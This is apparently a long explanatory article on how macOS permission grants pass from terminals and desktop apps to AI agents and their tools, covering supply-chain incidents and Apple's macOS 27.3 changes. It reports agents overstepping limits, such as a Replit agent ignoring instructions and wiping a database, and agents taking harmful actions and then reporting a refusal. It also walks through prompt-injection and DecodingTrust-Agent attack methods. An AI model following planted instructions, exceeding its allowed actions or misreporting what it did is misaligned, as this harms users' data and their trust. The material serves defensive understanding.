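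Qt's developer reproduced this with a small test app that read the calendar folder. When he opened it from the Finder, the dialog named the test app. When he started it by typing its path in iTerm, a third-party terminal app, the dialog named iTerm. CLion and Visual Studio Code, code editors of the kind people run coding agents in every day, also became responsible for programs launched from them. Those tests predate Qt Creator 7, so the editors may behave differently now.

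Some developers have given apps such as Qt Creator and iTerm every permission they could need. A reader of Tsai's blog post *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, which quotes Qt's account, replied that Qt Creator had "every single permission imaginable" on their Mac, and so did iTerm. An agent started in that reader's iTerm could use all of those permissions from its first command.

### From a terminal to a third-party package

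Suppose a developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script and left it on. Later, the developer starts a coding agent in Terminal and asks it to fix a bug. The agent starts a tool server, a small JavaScript program that lets it search the project's manuals. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. To read PDF files, the server loads a package, reusable code that someone else wrote.

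| Link in the chain | Program that runs | Name macOS checks | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Terminal | Terminal | Terminal's switch is on under Full Disk Access |
| Coding agent | The agent's own program | Terminal | The agent's text in the Terminal window, but no macOS prompt |
| Tool server | Node.js, which runs JavaScript | Terminal | Perhaps a question from the agent about using the server, but no macOS prompt |
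| Third-party package | The same copy of Node.js | Terminal | Nothing |

If the package tries to open Mail's files, tccd traces the request from Node through the agent and the shell to Terminal. It finds Terminal's grant and lets the package read the email. The code requirement stored with the grant describes Terminal, and Apple's signature on Terminal meets it. Any signature on the package doesn't affect the decision.

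The server loads the PDF package's code into a Node process that is already running, so macOS doesn't treat the package as a separate program. Even if TCC were stricter and checked every process under its own name, it would identify only Node and couldn't allow the server while refusing the package.

Without Full Disk Access, the package couldn't read Mail's files, and no dialog would appear. If it tried to read the Documents folder instead, the user might see a dialog requesting access for Terminal. The request would look reasonable to someone who had just asked an agent to work on documents. Clicking Allow would store a grant for Terminal, which would also cover other programs run from Terminal later.

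### Desktop agents

A parent app is normally responsible for its helper apps, according to The Eclectic Light Company. The commands and tool servers that a desktop agent starts should therefore use the permissions that the user gave the desktop app.

The same agent can have different access depending on where the user starts it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code runs both in a terminal and in the Code tab of its desktop app. If the terminal has Full Disk Access, Claude Code can read the user's email when started there, which may surprise a user who refused that permission to the desktop app.

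The dialog can show a name other than the desktop app's. In *Permissions issue with Noteplan3 folder*, a user reports that after an update to the Claude app, a dialog requested access to other apps' data for "claude" whenever a skill read notes from the NotePlan app. The lower-case name suggests that macOS attributed the request to the agent's command-line program instead of the desktop app, although the post doesn't establish this.

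A desktop agent can also start programs that its user has forgotten about. A user in *1password-cli op command causes "would like to access data from other apps"* (2026) saw a similar dialog on opening Claude Desktop, although nobody had asked the agent to use 1Password. The cause was a line in the user's shell settings file that loaded command completion for 1Password's command-line tool, and the dialog stopped when the user disabled that line. Claude Desktop had apparently started a shell, which runs the commands in that file each time it starts.

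Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, explains that macOS 27 now refuses access to another developer's app data by default, without showing a dialog. The user can allow it only in System Settings. An agent that is refused access may conclude that the file is missing and tell the user so.

### Agents that run in the background

macOS starts background services through a process called launchd, so they have no terminal or desktop app above them in the chain. The system therefore needs another way to connect each service to an app the user would recognise. The service's developer can name that app in the configuration file that launchd reads, according to Apple's *TN3179*, a technical note about access to devices on the local network.

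If nothing connects the service to an app, the user may have to approve a program they don't recognise. OpenClaw tells users whose Gateway can't reach devices on their network to look for an entry in System Settings that is often called "node". For a background script that can't read protected files, the Eclectic Light Company's log study advises users to try adding the tool, the script, the shell and any app that runs them to the Full Disk Access list, in that order. Sometimes only the shell works, so the user has to give bash Full Disk Access for the sake of one script.

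Developers ran into the same limits before Mojave's release. *The Rules for Full Disk Access* (2018) reports tests on a beta version in which listing an app covered the child processes it launched but not a helper that something else launched in the background. Another developer's helper ran as root and still couldn't read protected folders, even with the main app listed. Some of the faults in the thread disappeared in later versions, but Apple's guidance still distinguishes between a helper that the app starts and one that launchd starts.

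According to Apple's technical note, macOS automatically allows local network access for command-line tools run from Terminal, including any child processes they start. An agent in Terminal can therefore contact a printer, a storage drive or the home router without a prompt. LaunchAgents don't get this exemption, so a command that works in Terminal may fail from OpenClaw's Gateway. In *Unclear working of Local Network Privacy feature on macOS Sequoia*, an Apple engineer says Terminal is exempt because it is a system app, so a terminal from another developer may not be.

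Permission dialogs are also less likely to appear for background services. Dialogs for the Documents folder and similar places appear only when the program runs in a desktop login session. Otherwise macOS uses the decision on record, or refuses if there is none, according to a post by an Apple engineer on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum page. A task that can open files when a user tests it in Terminal may therefore be refused access to the same files when it runs on a schedule. For local network access, macOS may fail to show the alert if the program exits immediately after its attempt fails.

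### Agents that open another app

An agent can open a separate app with the `open` command, which works much like double-clicking it in the Finder. The new app's parent is launchd, and macOS treats the app as responsible for itself. If an agent in Terminal opens a photo editor this way, the editor uses its own grants, and macOS shows permission prompts in the editor's name.

If the agent directly runs the program file inside the app, as Qt's developer did in iTerm, the terminal is responsible instead. In *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, a developer was surprised that an app launched from Terminal could read the Documents folder without a prompt. Terminal already had access to the folder. An Apple engineer declined to explain the details because they were "both complex and subject to change".

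Access doesn't pass in the other direction. An agent that opens Mail can't read Mail's files just because Mail can.

The table summarises which grants apply in the usual case.

| How the program starts | Grants that macOS usually checks |
|---|---|
| An agent runs it as a command in Terminal | Terminal's |
| A desktop agent starts it as a helper | The desktop app's |
| launchd starts it, and its settings name an app | That app's |
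| launchd starts it, and nothing connects it to an app | Its own, or those of the runtime or shell that runs it |
| An agent opens it as a separate app | Its own |

### When a child has its own permissions

A parent program can also make a child program responsible for its own permission requests by setting an option, known as disclaiming, when it starts the child. A Qt developer found this option in the debugger LLDB and added it to Qt Creator. Qt lists the inherited permissions among the bugs fixed in version 7.0.0. Apps launched from Qt Creator then had to get their own permissions.

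Electron, a framework for building desktop apps with web technology, has the same option. Its documentation recommends the option for child processes that run third-party or untrusted code, as many of the tool servers that agents use do. If an agent's developer started each server this way, a server that only searched manuals would have no access to the user's email. But the option is off by default, and a server that needed the Documents folder would have to request access separately.

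macOS can store an agent's permissions separately from those of the app that starts it. Xcode 26.3, released in February 2026, was the first version of Xcode to include autonomous coding agents, according to iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support* (2026). In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, drewolbrich describes accidentally refusing the agent's request for access to the Desktop folder. TCC, the macOS permission system, stored the refusal under the path of the agent's own program, not under Xcode, so the agent couldn't read files on the Desktop, but Xcode's ordinary Claude assistant still could when the developer attached them to a chat.

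The separation worked as a safeguard, because the agent got none of Xcode's access to the Desktop and the developer could refuse the agent access without affecting the rest of the app. Changing that decision was much harder. Apple had listed the problem as a known issue and told users to adjust the permission in System Settings, but the developer couldn't find the agent under Files & Folders. tccutil didn't help either, because it expects a bundle identifier and the agent had only a path. The forum thread doesn't explain how Xcode starts the agent, so it isn't clear whether Apple used the disclaiming option.

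A child process may also break its link to the responsible app by accident. The Apple engineer's post says that macOS finds the responsible app using heuristics (rules that work in most cases), and that in his experience these fail most often when a child does something odd, such as detaching itself to run as a background service. Closing the parent may also cause problems. The Eclectic Light Company's *How local network privacy could affect you* (2026) mentions reports of trouble with local network access when someone closes Terminal while programs started from it are still running.

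### The Python helper that couldn't use its parent's permissions

In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a company describes a monitoring product made of two programs. The first was an ordinary Mac app that requested Screen Recording, Input Monitoring and Accessibility permissions. It then started a Python helper that was supposed to take the screenshots and track keyboard input. The same developer had signed both programs, and the helper was inside the app's own folder.

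The user granted all three permissions to the app, but the company reported that the helper couldn't use them. Its developers tried keeping the app in the foreground while it requested access. They also had the app monitor input itself, hoping this would keep the permission available to the helper. They added an entitlement with "inherit" in its name too, but this was unlikely to pass on a TCC permission because it relates to the App Sandbox, where a child process takes on its parent's restrictions.

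An Apple engineer replied that macOS generally follows the chain from child to parent to decide which program is responsible. He said this might fail because the child is doing something that breaks the chain, or because macOS doesn't follow the chain as a developer expects.

He then tested this himself on macOS 15.7.1. He gave a test app Input Monitoring permission, confirmed that the app could follow input, and changed its settings so that a child process did the monitoring instead. The child process could monitor input without another prompt because macOS had traced it to its parent and used the parent's permission.

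The test shows that a child process can inherit Input Monitoring permission, so the company's failure wasn't the general rule. The test didn't cover Screen Recording or Accessibility, and the engineer's child process wasn't the company's Python program. He finished by asking whether the helper was meant to keep running after the app had quit. Inheritance could plausibly fail in that case, but the thread ends without an answer or a known cause.

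With agents too, the user approves one program and other programs do the work. A tool may or may not have the agent's access. When a tool fails, the user may be tempted to give the permission directly to the program that macOS names, often Python or Node.

### Why a runtime shouldn't have its own grant

Python and Node are runtimes, programs that run code written in a particular language. According to the Apple engineer's post, the runtime opens files on a script's behalf, so macOS can't distinguish what the script does from what the runtime does. If a user gives the runtime access to the Desktop so that one script can tidy it, any other script that the runtime runs could use that access too.

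OpenClaw's documentation gives the same warning about Accessibility. If a shared copy of Node gets the permission, any JavaScript package launched through it may be able to operate the user's apps. It tells users to treat a "node" entry as permission for the whole runtime, and to avoid creating one unless they trust every script and package that uses that copy. Anyone who has already created an entry without that trust should remove it.

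OpenClaw recommends giving the Accessibility permission to its own Mac app, or to another signed helper with its own bundle identifier. This is better because unrelated JavaScript programs on the Mac don't run through OpenClaw's app. But it doesn't isolate the agent's tools from one another, since any ordinary child process the app starts may still be able to use the app's permission.

A grant to a terminal applies to whatever the user or an agent runs in that terminal, in any language, but not to a script that launchd runs elsewhere. A grant to Node applies to JavaScript wherever macOS checks Node's own permission, including in background services that the user never sees. Both grants are broad, but the terminal's probably covers more for a developer who does everything in one terminal, including running agents. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Full Disk Access on for Terminal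 any longer than necessary, because one flawed or malicious tool is enough to cause harm.

The Apple engineer suggests packaging a script as a standalone program so that macOS can recognise it by its own signature. This is easy with AppleScript, which can export a script as a signed app, and harder with shell scripts. It is also possible to add a single command-line tool to a permission list, but a user reports in *How to grant Full Disk Access for binary executables on Tahoe (26.1)* (2025) that tools could be missing from the Full Disk Access and Screen Recording lists in macOS 26.1. Someone who can't get either option to work may well give up and approve the terminal instead.

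### Why the agent's own prompts don't limit its tools

Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command, sometimes so often that developers try to reduce the requests. According to a developer in *Xcode 27 Beta 1*, Xcode's Gemini agent was instructed to use simple commands such as `ls` and `find` sparingly, because the user might have to approve each one.

When an agent asks the user to approve a command, the agent's software keeps the answer and TCC has no record of it. If the user clicks Allow, the command runs with all the terminal's grants, including those it doesn't need. If the user clicks Deny, the agent shouldn't start the command, but the terminal keeps its access, and the next program started from it can use that access.

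An agent also asks the user to approve a command, not each action the command takes. Suppose an agent asks to run `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, and the user agrees because it looks harmless. The tests may load dozens of packages and start other programs, which the agent's software may not know about. If one of them opens the Messages database, tccd allows it because Terminal has Full Disk Access. The user sees no second prompt from macOS, which already has the permission on record, or from the agent, whose command was already approved.

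These prompts can still stop an obviously wrong command before it starts, which TCC wouldn't do. A sandbox can provide more protection because a child process inherits its parent's sandbox and macOS enforces the restrictions on both.

### The case for shared permissions

Apple has good reasons for making an app responsible for its helpers. Its technical note gives the example of an app whose helper tool contacts a device on the network. The alert should show the app's name and explanation, macOS should record one decision for the whole app, and System Settings should list the app under a name the user knows. Otherwise, a mail program with four helpers might need four approvals, some for programs whose names the user doesn't recognize.

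In *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode"*, developers describe using an MCP server to connect Xcode to the agent built into Cursor, a code editor. One of Cursor's helpers starts the server, and macOS asks whether to allow "cursor-vscode" to access Xcode. The prompt returned after a restart even though Allow had been clicked, and a user running several agents at once had to approve it several times in a row, although System Settings already showed access to Xcode as on.

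Cursor's staff confirmed that the helper lacked the entitlement for sending Apple events. It also used a generic identifier that other Electron apps may share, so macOS couldn't match each new helper process to one lasting identity. This may not fully explain why users had to keep approving access, because approvals for Safari, Calendar and Keynote persisted in the staff's own tests on macOS 26.4.

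Checking the parent's grants also improves security. Any program on a Mac can start `ls`, so if `ls` had permanent access to the calendar folder, an app that the user had refused could run `ls` to list the folder's files. In the log study, `ls` could list that folder only after Terminal had permission, so running `ls` gave Terminal no additional access.

Shared permissions are a problem for users whose apps start code from many sources. A user's decision about Terminal, which Apple wrote, also applies to a stranger's package that an agent has just downloaded. System Settings has no switch that gives Terminal access but withholds it from the programs Terminal starts. Only the developer of the parent program can separate their permissions, and most users can't tell whether the developer has done so.

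In Apple's example of a helper tool, the same company usually makes the helper and the app, so a user who trusts the app can reasonably trust the helper. But an agent's tools can come from anyone, and the model may choose which ones to run.

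## What happens when an agent or one of its tools is compromised

If an agent on a Mac already has Full Disk Access, an attacker can get the user's email by influencing a program that can use that grant, without having to bypass TCC.

An attacker can mislead the agent's model with planted text, put malicious code into a tool that the agent runs, or use malware already on the Mac to make a trusted app act on the malware's behalf. All three attacks can pass both of TCC's checks, which are whether the responsible process has a grant and whether its code signature matches the stored record.

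| Type of attack | What the attacker controls | Whose grants TCC checks | What TCC can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | The agent's, or those of its terminal | That the idea came from a stranger's text and not from the user |
| Malicious or altered tool | Code that the agent runs | Those of the app that started the tool | That the tool's code is harmful |
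| Malware that misuses a trusted app | A separate program on the Mac | The trusted app's | That another program is giving the app orders |

An attacker can use prompt injection without getting malicious code onto the Mac, but the model may ignore the planted text. Malicious code, once it is on the Mac, doesn't depend on the model.

### How planted text misleads an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent with Full Disk Access to summarise their email, and one email contains hidden instructions to collect private messages and send them to a stranger. If the model follows the instructions, the agent's software tries to open the Messages database, and tccd finds the grant and allows the access. TCC has no record of what the user asked for, so it can't distinguish this from a search the user requested.

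*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains why models are easy to mislead in this way. An agent's software keeps a running list of text that contains its own instructions, the user's request and the result of every tool call. The model reads this list each time it chooses the next step. An email the agent opens goes into the same list as the user's request, and the model has to work out which to obey. The developer's warnings against planted instructions are also just text in the list, so later text can override them.

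The researchers examined four open-source agents, including OpenClaw and one designed for security. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way. They also processed input and enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level. An operating system separates these jobs, so a program that misreads a document can't change the rules about which files it may open.

TCC has that separation because it runs outside the agent, so text planted in the agent's input can't change what it enforces. This makes it a stronger barrier than the agent's own rules. But TCC enforces only the user's decision about the whole program, and a program with Full Disk Access can reach nearly everything on the disk.

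### The DecodingTrust-Agent tests

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks on agents succeed. It simulates more than 50 environments, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and macOS, so that an agent can make a harmful mistake without hurting anyone. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks in 14 domains. In 3,876 of them, an attacker tries to make the agent do something harmful. The rest test whether the agent can still do ordinary work.

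An automated attacker developed the attacks by trial and error, varying the planted material and where it appeared, and people then reviewed the results. A program checked the simulated environment after each attack to see whether it had worked, for example whether an unauthorised payment had gone through. In some tasks a third party had planted the instructions and the user was innocent, while in others the user was the attacker.

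The researchers tested OpenClaw, Claude Code and agents built with Google's and OpenAI's development kits, using models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When a third party planted the instructions, attacks succeeded most often against agents built with Google's kit (55.7%). When the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded most often against OpenClaw running DeepSeek's model (59.6%). Claude Code was the most resistant, but more than 25% of attacks on it succeeded.

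These rates combine many environments, so they don't show how often an attack succeeds on a Mac. Two of the researchers' detailed examples involve macOS. In one, planted Slack messages, including a fake confirmation from a colleague, lead the agent to download malware and run it on the user's computer. In the other, an altered skill and a planted email together make the agent delete large numbers of files.

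On a real Mac, TCC probably wouldn't have stopped the download, because an agent with its own browser tool can open a link and save a file without any of the grants discussed here. macOS has separate checks for downloaded programs. The command in the deletion example would probably do little on a real Mac, because it targets the folder where Linux keeps users' files, and macOS keeps them somewhere else. The simulated Mac may therefore differ from a real one in the details that matter for file permissions.

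The rates also apply to a determined attacker, because the researchers kept attacks that worked. Most text planted in ordinary email will be cruder. Developers have released newer models since the tests.

Instructions hidden in a skill or a tool's description misled agents more often than instructions in an email or a web page. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat emails and web pages as outside content but trust the tools they have been given. Agents were also more vulnerable in communication apps than in payment apps, which matters on a Mac because Full Disk Access exposes email and messages.

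Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. The researchers think this happens because the agents call several tools at once, before considering what each call will do. A user who sees a refusal therefore can't assume that the agent took no action.

### When the data is already in the session

TCC has no control over where an agent sends data that it has already read.

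*CVE-2026-14898*, from the security company Rapid7, describes a flaw in OpenAI's Codex app that could allow planted text to make the app send information from the current session to an attacker's server without a click from the user. That information could include source code, data from connected tools and API keys, which give programs access to online services. Rapid7 knows of no attack that used the flaw.

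An attacker can steal information already in an agent's conversation without a new permission. If the agent had read a private email earlier in the session, turning off Full Disk Access wouldn't remove it from the conversation. Starting a new session for unrelated work would help more, because that session would contain less to steal.

### Malicious skills and packages

Skills can carry both planted text and malicious code, because the written instructions may come with programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces for OpenClaw and similar agents offer more than a million skills. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. That is a small fraction, but it includes only those VirusTotal found.

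The written instructions in a malicious skill work like any other prompt injection, and a cautious model may refuse to follow them. But once the agent starts code from a bundled program or package, that code runs without the model having to agree to what it does. TCC usually checks the code's access against the permissions granted to the agent's app or terminal.

This risk remains even when tools are chosen carefully, because a tool can be safe for years and then change. Most JavaScript tools load packages by other developers, and those packages load more packages. An attacker who takes over one developer's account can publish a harmful update under a trusted name, and programs that install updates automatically will fetch it.

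### The Axios compromise

On 31 March 2026, attackers used a hijacked developer account to publish two infected versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library that lets programs send requests to web servers. CPO Magazine reports that these versions were available for three hours and installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone control a computer from elsewhere. Google linked the campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the unrelated news outlet Axios.

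One system that downloaded an infected version and ran the malicious code was an automated process that helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the process had access to a signing certificate and to the material OpenAI uses for notarization, Apple's malware check for apps distributed outside the App Store. The certificate covered ChatGPT, Codex, the command-line version of Codex, and Atlas, OpenAI's browser.

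OpenAI concluded that the malware probably hadn't stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the certificate became available to the process. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or misused the certificate. It still treated the certificate as compromised and brought in an outside forensics firm.

The cause was a configuration mistake. The process used a label that can point to different versions of a component over time, when it should have named one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. Waiting even a day before installing new releases would probably have avoided this one, which was online for three hours.

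OpenAI began signing its apps with a new certificate and worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old one. It gave users until 8 May to update before fully revoking the old certificate, because revoking it immediately could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Some people who still had an old version then saw macOS warnings that ChatGPT or Atlas was malware. AppleInsider's *If your Mac is saying the ChatGPT app is malware* advises reinstalling the app directly from OpenAI.

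Days later, OpenAI had to replace its certificates again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware in another JavaScript library reached two employees' computers. This time the attackers stole some credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. These repositories also contained signing certificates for several platforms, including macOS. OpenAI found no misuse of the credentials or certificates, and asked Mac users to update by 12 June.

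After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce protections such as a minimum age for new packages, but the two employees' computers didn't have them yet. OpenAI ran malicious packages twice in two months despite its resources, so a developer who lets an agent install whatever a project needs can hardly expect to avoid them.

### What someone could do with a stolen signature

A stolen signing certificate matters to TCC because the stored code requirement usually checks the developer's team identifier and not one particular certificate.

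OpenAI tells businesses that its team identifier stayed the same when the certificate changed. Code that a thief signed with the old certificate and gave ChatGPT's bundle identifier would therefore probably meet the requirement. If the user had granted ChatGPT Full Disk Access, the fake could read Mail's files without a prompt, and System Settings would show nothing new.

The thief would still have to get the fake onto the Mac and start it. OpenAI says that macOS would block the fake by default because it wouldn't be notarized, unless the user deliberately bypassed the warning. After the revocation, macOS would block new downloads and launches of anything signed with the old certificate. The user relies on these checks, which take place before the program runs, because a fake that got past them would match TCC's stored record.

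Malicious code in a genuine update would have been worse. It would have carried OpenAI's real signature and arrived through the app's own updater, so attackers would not have had to trick the user. It could have used any permissions the user had already granted the app. OpenAI checked its published software for unauthorised changes and found none.

### A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app

Malware doesn't need a stolen signature if it can send commands to the real app. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, which works on macOS security, found that ChatGPT's Mac app allowed this. OpenAI lists the flaw as CVE-2026-100754 and fixed it in version 26.924.20706, according to the news site Infobae, which cites WIRED. OpenAI published the fix on 25 September 2026.

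The ChatGPT app consists of several programs that pass requests to one another. They check that a request comes from OpenAI's own software before accepting it. The check was incomplete, so a malicious program could pass instructions through a genuine component to the app's main process.

An attacker could read all the conversations the app had stored and make ChatGPT open a browser or other sensitive apps. The French technology site Clubic adds that the attacker could use the user's browser sessions, and that macOS gave no warning because it treated the requests as legitimate instructions from OpenAI's software.

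The attack worked only if malware was already running on the Mac, so nobody could use the flaw remotely or just by sending a message. Malware normally has only the access that the user or another flaw gives it, but through ChatGPT it could misuse permissions that the user had given to a company they trusted. According to Clubic, many users had granted the app Full Disk Access. The obvious danger on such a Mac would be malware reading Mail or Messages files, although neither report describes anyone using the flaw to do this.

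Attackers can also get malware onto a Mac without exploiting a security flaw. AppleInsider's *Mac malware doesn't need a security flaw when users do the work* (2026) cites a report by the security company Bitdefender, which found that attackers increasingly use browser scams to persuade people to bypass Apple's protections.

Patrick Wardle, who founded Objective-See, considered the ChatGPT flaw extremely easy to exploit. He compared AI agents to a building caretaker with keys to every room. OpenAI spokesman Shane Bauer replied that the company was still improving its security practices but needed to move faster. The reports mention no confirmed victims and no evidence of attacks before the fix.

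Wardle also found a poorly protected login token in the dictation feature of Meta's Muse, and Meta has fixed the flaw. He sent OpenAI another report about the connection between ChatGPT and dots, and the company was still examining it when Infobae and Clubic published their articles. Both sites said he would discuss more flaws in Mac AI apps at the Objective by the Sea conference in November.

In 2024, ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations as plain text in an unprotected folder, where any other program could read them without permission, according to Computing's *ChatGPT's Mac app exposed user conversations*. OpenAI then encrypted the conversations, but encryption gives little protection against a program that can control the app.

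### The same weakness in an Apple app

Apple's own software has had a similar problem. Archive Utility, the Mac's built-in program for opening compressed files, used to have nearly unrestricted access to the disk. Mysk's *CVE-2026-28910* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this access to bypass TCC and the App Sandbox and reach protected files belonging to apps such as Safari, Messages and Notes.

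The attack needed no special permissions or administrator rights. It worked on macOS 26.0 to 26.3.2 and probably on earlier versions, which Mysk hadn't tested. Apple removed the weakness in macOS 26.4.

The ChatGPT flaw was most dangerous to people who had given the app broad permissions. Archive Utility's access came with macOS, so its flaw also exposed users who had refused every agent's requests, and only updating the system protected them.

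### How much one compromised tool can reach

Suppose a coding agent runs in a terminal and starts a tool server that loads an altered package, as OpenAI's signing process did. The agent's software doesn't confine the tool, and the user hasn't approved Screen Recording, Automation or access to any particular folder. The table compares what the package could do if the terminal had no permissions, Full Disk Access alone, or both Full Disk Access and Accessibility.

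| What the package tries to do | No grants | Full Disk Access | Full Disk Access and Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project and most unprotected files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy SSH keys and access tokens from ordinary settings files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Computer History's summaries, if they exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send what it has read over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
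| Read the Documents folder | Only if the user agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Read Mail, Messages and Safari data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read deleted files in Time Machine backups | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read a conversation in an open Signal window | No | No | Yes |
| Send an email by operating Mail | No | No | Yes |
| Follow what the user types | No | No | Probably, except in protected password fields |
| Take screenshots of other apps | No | No | Probably not |
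| Read another user's private files | No | No | No |

Even if the user has granted no macOS permissions, a compromised package can copy a developer's server credentials and send them to an attacker. It can also change the project's code, which may spread the compromise to everyone who installs the finished software. macOS doesn't show a prompt for either action.

**Full Disk Access alone.** The package can also copy the user's private history, including years of email and messages, without opening Mail or Messages. It can damage the files too. The new approval screen in the second beta of macOS 27.3 warns that an app with this permission can "Read, Change, Delete and Export all your Data", according to Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok*. The screen also mentions hidden and recently deleted photos, and the ability to browse as the user. That last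 warning probably refers to the browser data that keeps people signed in to websites, which a thief could use without their passwords.

With **Full Disk Access and Accessibility**, the package can also operate the user's apps and read what they display. It can send messages to the user's contacts from the user's account and use the message archive to make them convincing.

Full Disk Access will often be enough for an attacker who only wants information. Copying a mail archive shows nothing on the screen, whereas someone at the Mac might notice a window opening.

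How much each grant adds to the danger of a compromise depends on what the user keeps on the Mac. The most damaging theft from a developer may require no grants, while most of the danger to someone who uses the Mac mostly for email and messages comes from granting Full Disk Access.

Prompt injection could reach the same data through the same terminal, but less reliably. The model has to follow the injected instructions at each step, and the agent may require the user's approval before it runs a command. The altered package needs only one approval, for the tool that loads it, and the user may have given that weeks earlier.

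### Harm that people have suffered

The flaws in ChatGPT, Codex and Archive Utility are real, but their existence doesn't show that anyone was harmed by them. The DecodingTrust-Agent attacks took place in a simulation. The Axios and TanStack attacks were crimes against real companies, and OpenAI confirmed losing a limited set of its own credentials, not its customers' data.

The clearest losses involving agents came from mistakes rather than attacks. BGR's *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* lists several. An agent from the coding company Replit ignored an instruction to leave a project's code alone and wiped a live database. Google's Antigravity cleared a developer's local drive, including personal files. An agent in Cursor deleted the startup PocketOS's main database and its backups.

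BGR doesn't connect any of these losses to a TCC grant, and the databases were outside TCC's protection. But TCC can't distinguish between a mistake, an attack and what the user wants. If an agent with Full Disk Access misunderstands a request to tidy up old mail, macOS will let it delete the wrong messages.

The lack of known victims is also weaker evidence than for many other crimes, because malicious code that uses a valid grant triggers no prompt and leaves the switch in System Settings unchanged. Someone whose messages were stolen this way might find out only when the thief used them.

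## What Apple is changing in macOS 27.3

An attacker who misuses a valid grant triggers no prompt, so users have their best chance to limit the damage when they decide what to grant. In macOS 27.3, Apple is changing how users make that decision. The update was still in beta on 3 December 2026, the date of the newest prompts in Pplware's *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (2026). According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, the final version was expected later that month, and details may change before then.

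### The statement of 2 October 2026

Apple announced its plans in a post to developers, which No Film School's *Here’s Why Apple is Issuing a Warning Against Users Giving Their AI* reprints in full. According to the post, Full Disk Access bypasses most of the controls on private data so that backup apps can work properly. Apple said some developers were using it in ways that could expose a user's files, mail, messages and browsing history without the user fully understanding the risk. It also said a communication app with this access can compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to.

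Apple promised controls that would let users grant this access only through "very explicit user action", and said the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. It published the post days after the dispute over Muse but didn't mention Muse. Apple didn't describe the controls or give a date for them, as Pogorelec (2026) noted at the time in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*.

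Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, called Apple's explanation of Full Disk Access "nonsense". Only a handful of the apps with the permission on his MacBook Pro made backups. The others included the launcher Alfred, the file organiser Hazel, Apple's own Pixelmator Pro and an American football game. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, had given the permission to three apps on one Mac, only one of them for backups.

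Voorhees is right about how people use Full Disk Access, though Apple may well have created it for backups. He worried that Apple might restrict it to certain kinds of app, but the betas haven't done that, and users can still give it to an agent.

### What the first beta contained

Apple released the first beta on 3 November. A researcher known as pdfu examined its code and found two unfinished changes, according to IBTimes UK.

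One change in macOS 27.3 would stop the system from adding an app to the Full Disk Access list after denying it access to a protected file, so the user would have to add the app by hand. The other change, called Private Folders, would let users approve protected folders one at a time. It wasn't clear then whether these could include the folder that holds the Messages database.

### Letting an agent control other apps

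The new controls became visible in beta 2, which Apple released on 16 November. It replaced Device Control and Data Access with two settings, Accessibility and System & App Protection Override. The Mac developer Michael Tsai tried the second setting and describes how it works in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026). A user who wants an agent to sort email by operating Mail would do roughly the following.

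1. The user opens System & App Protection Override in System Settings. In beta 2 Tsai found no list of apps there, so the user clicks the plus button and selects the agent.
2. The user clicks Choose Apps and picks Mail. This doesn't let the agent operate Messages or any other app.
3. The user decides whether macOS should ask each time the agent operates Mail or always allow it. According to Mynavi News, the user makes this choice separately for each app the agent may control.
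4. When the agent operates Mail, a blue indicator appears in the menu bar.

Instead of choosing apps, the user can click Override System Protections, which gives the agent control of everything. macOS then shows a large dialog with several red OK buttons. Apple's support document, which Tsai quotes, tells users to confirm each thing the app will be able to do:

- read, change, delete and export all the user's data
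- view hidden and recently deleted photos
- browse websites as the user
- control the Mac, its apps and its settings
- monitor everything the user does.

The last item covers background windows and every keystroke, according to another passage of the document quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

Tsai concluded that the dialog probably doesn't also grant Full Disk Access, although it looks as though it does. The warning about all the user's data therefore seems to describe what an agent could reach by operating other apps, rather than by accessing files directly.

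### Letting an agent read protected files

When some apps ask for Full Disk Access, the user can similarly select particular protected folders instead, and macOS keeps protecting the rest. Mynavi gives the example of a search tool that gets access only to the folder it has to search. Apple's document says "some apps", so users may not see this choice for every agent.

To grant full access, a user has to confirm a list of powers here too. The screen includes a warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data from" the app, according to Engadget. Apple's support document also mentions data from other user accounts, which someone sharing a Mac might not expect.

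Help Net Security reports that Apple told developers to change how they introduce their apps to new users and to make sure the apps still work when they can access only a few folders or other apps.

### The menu bar indicator

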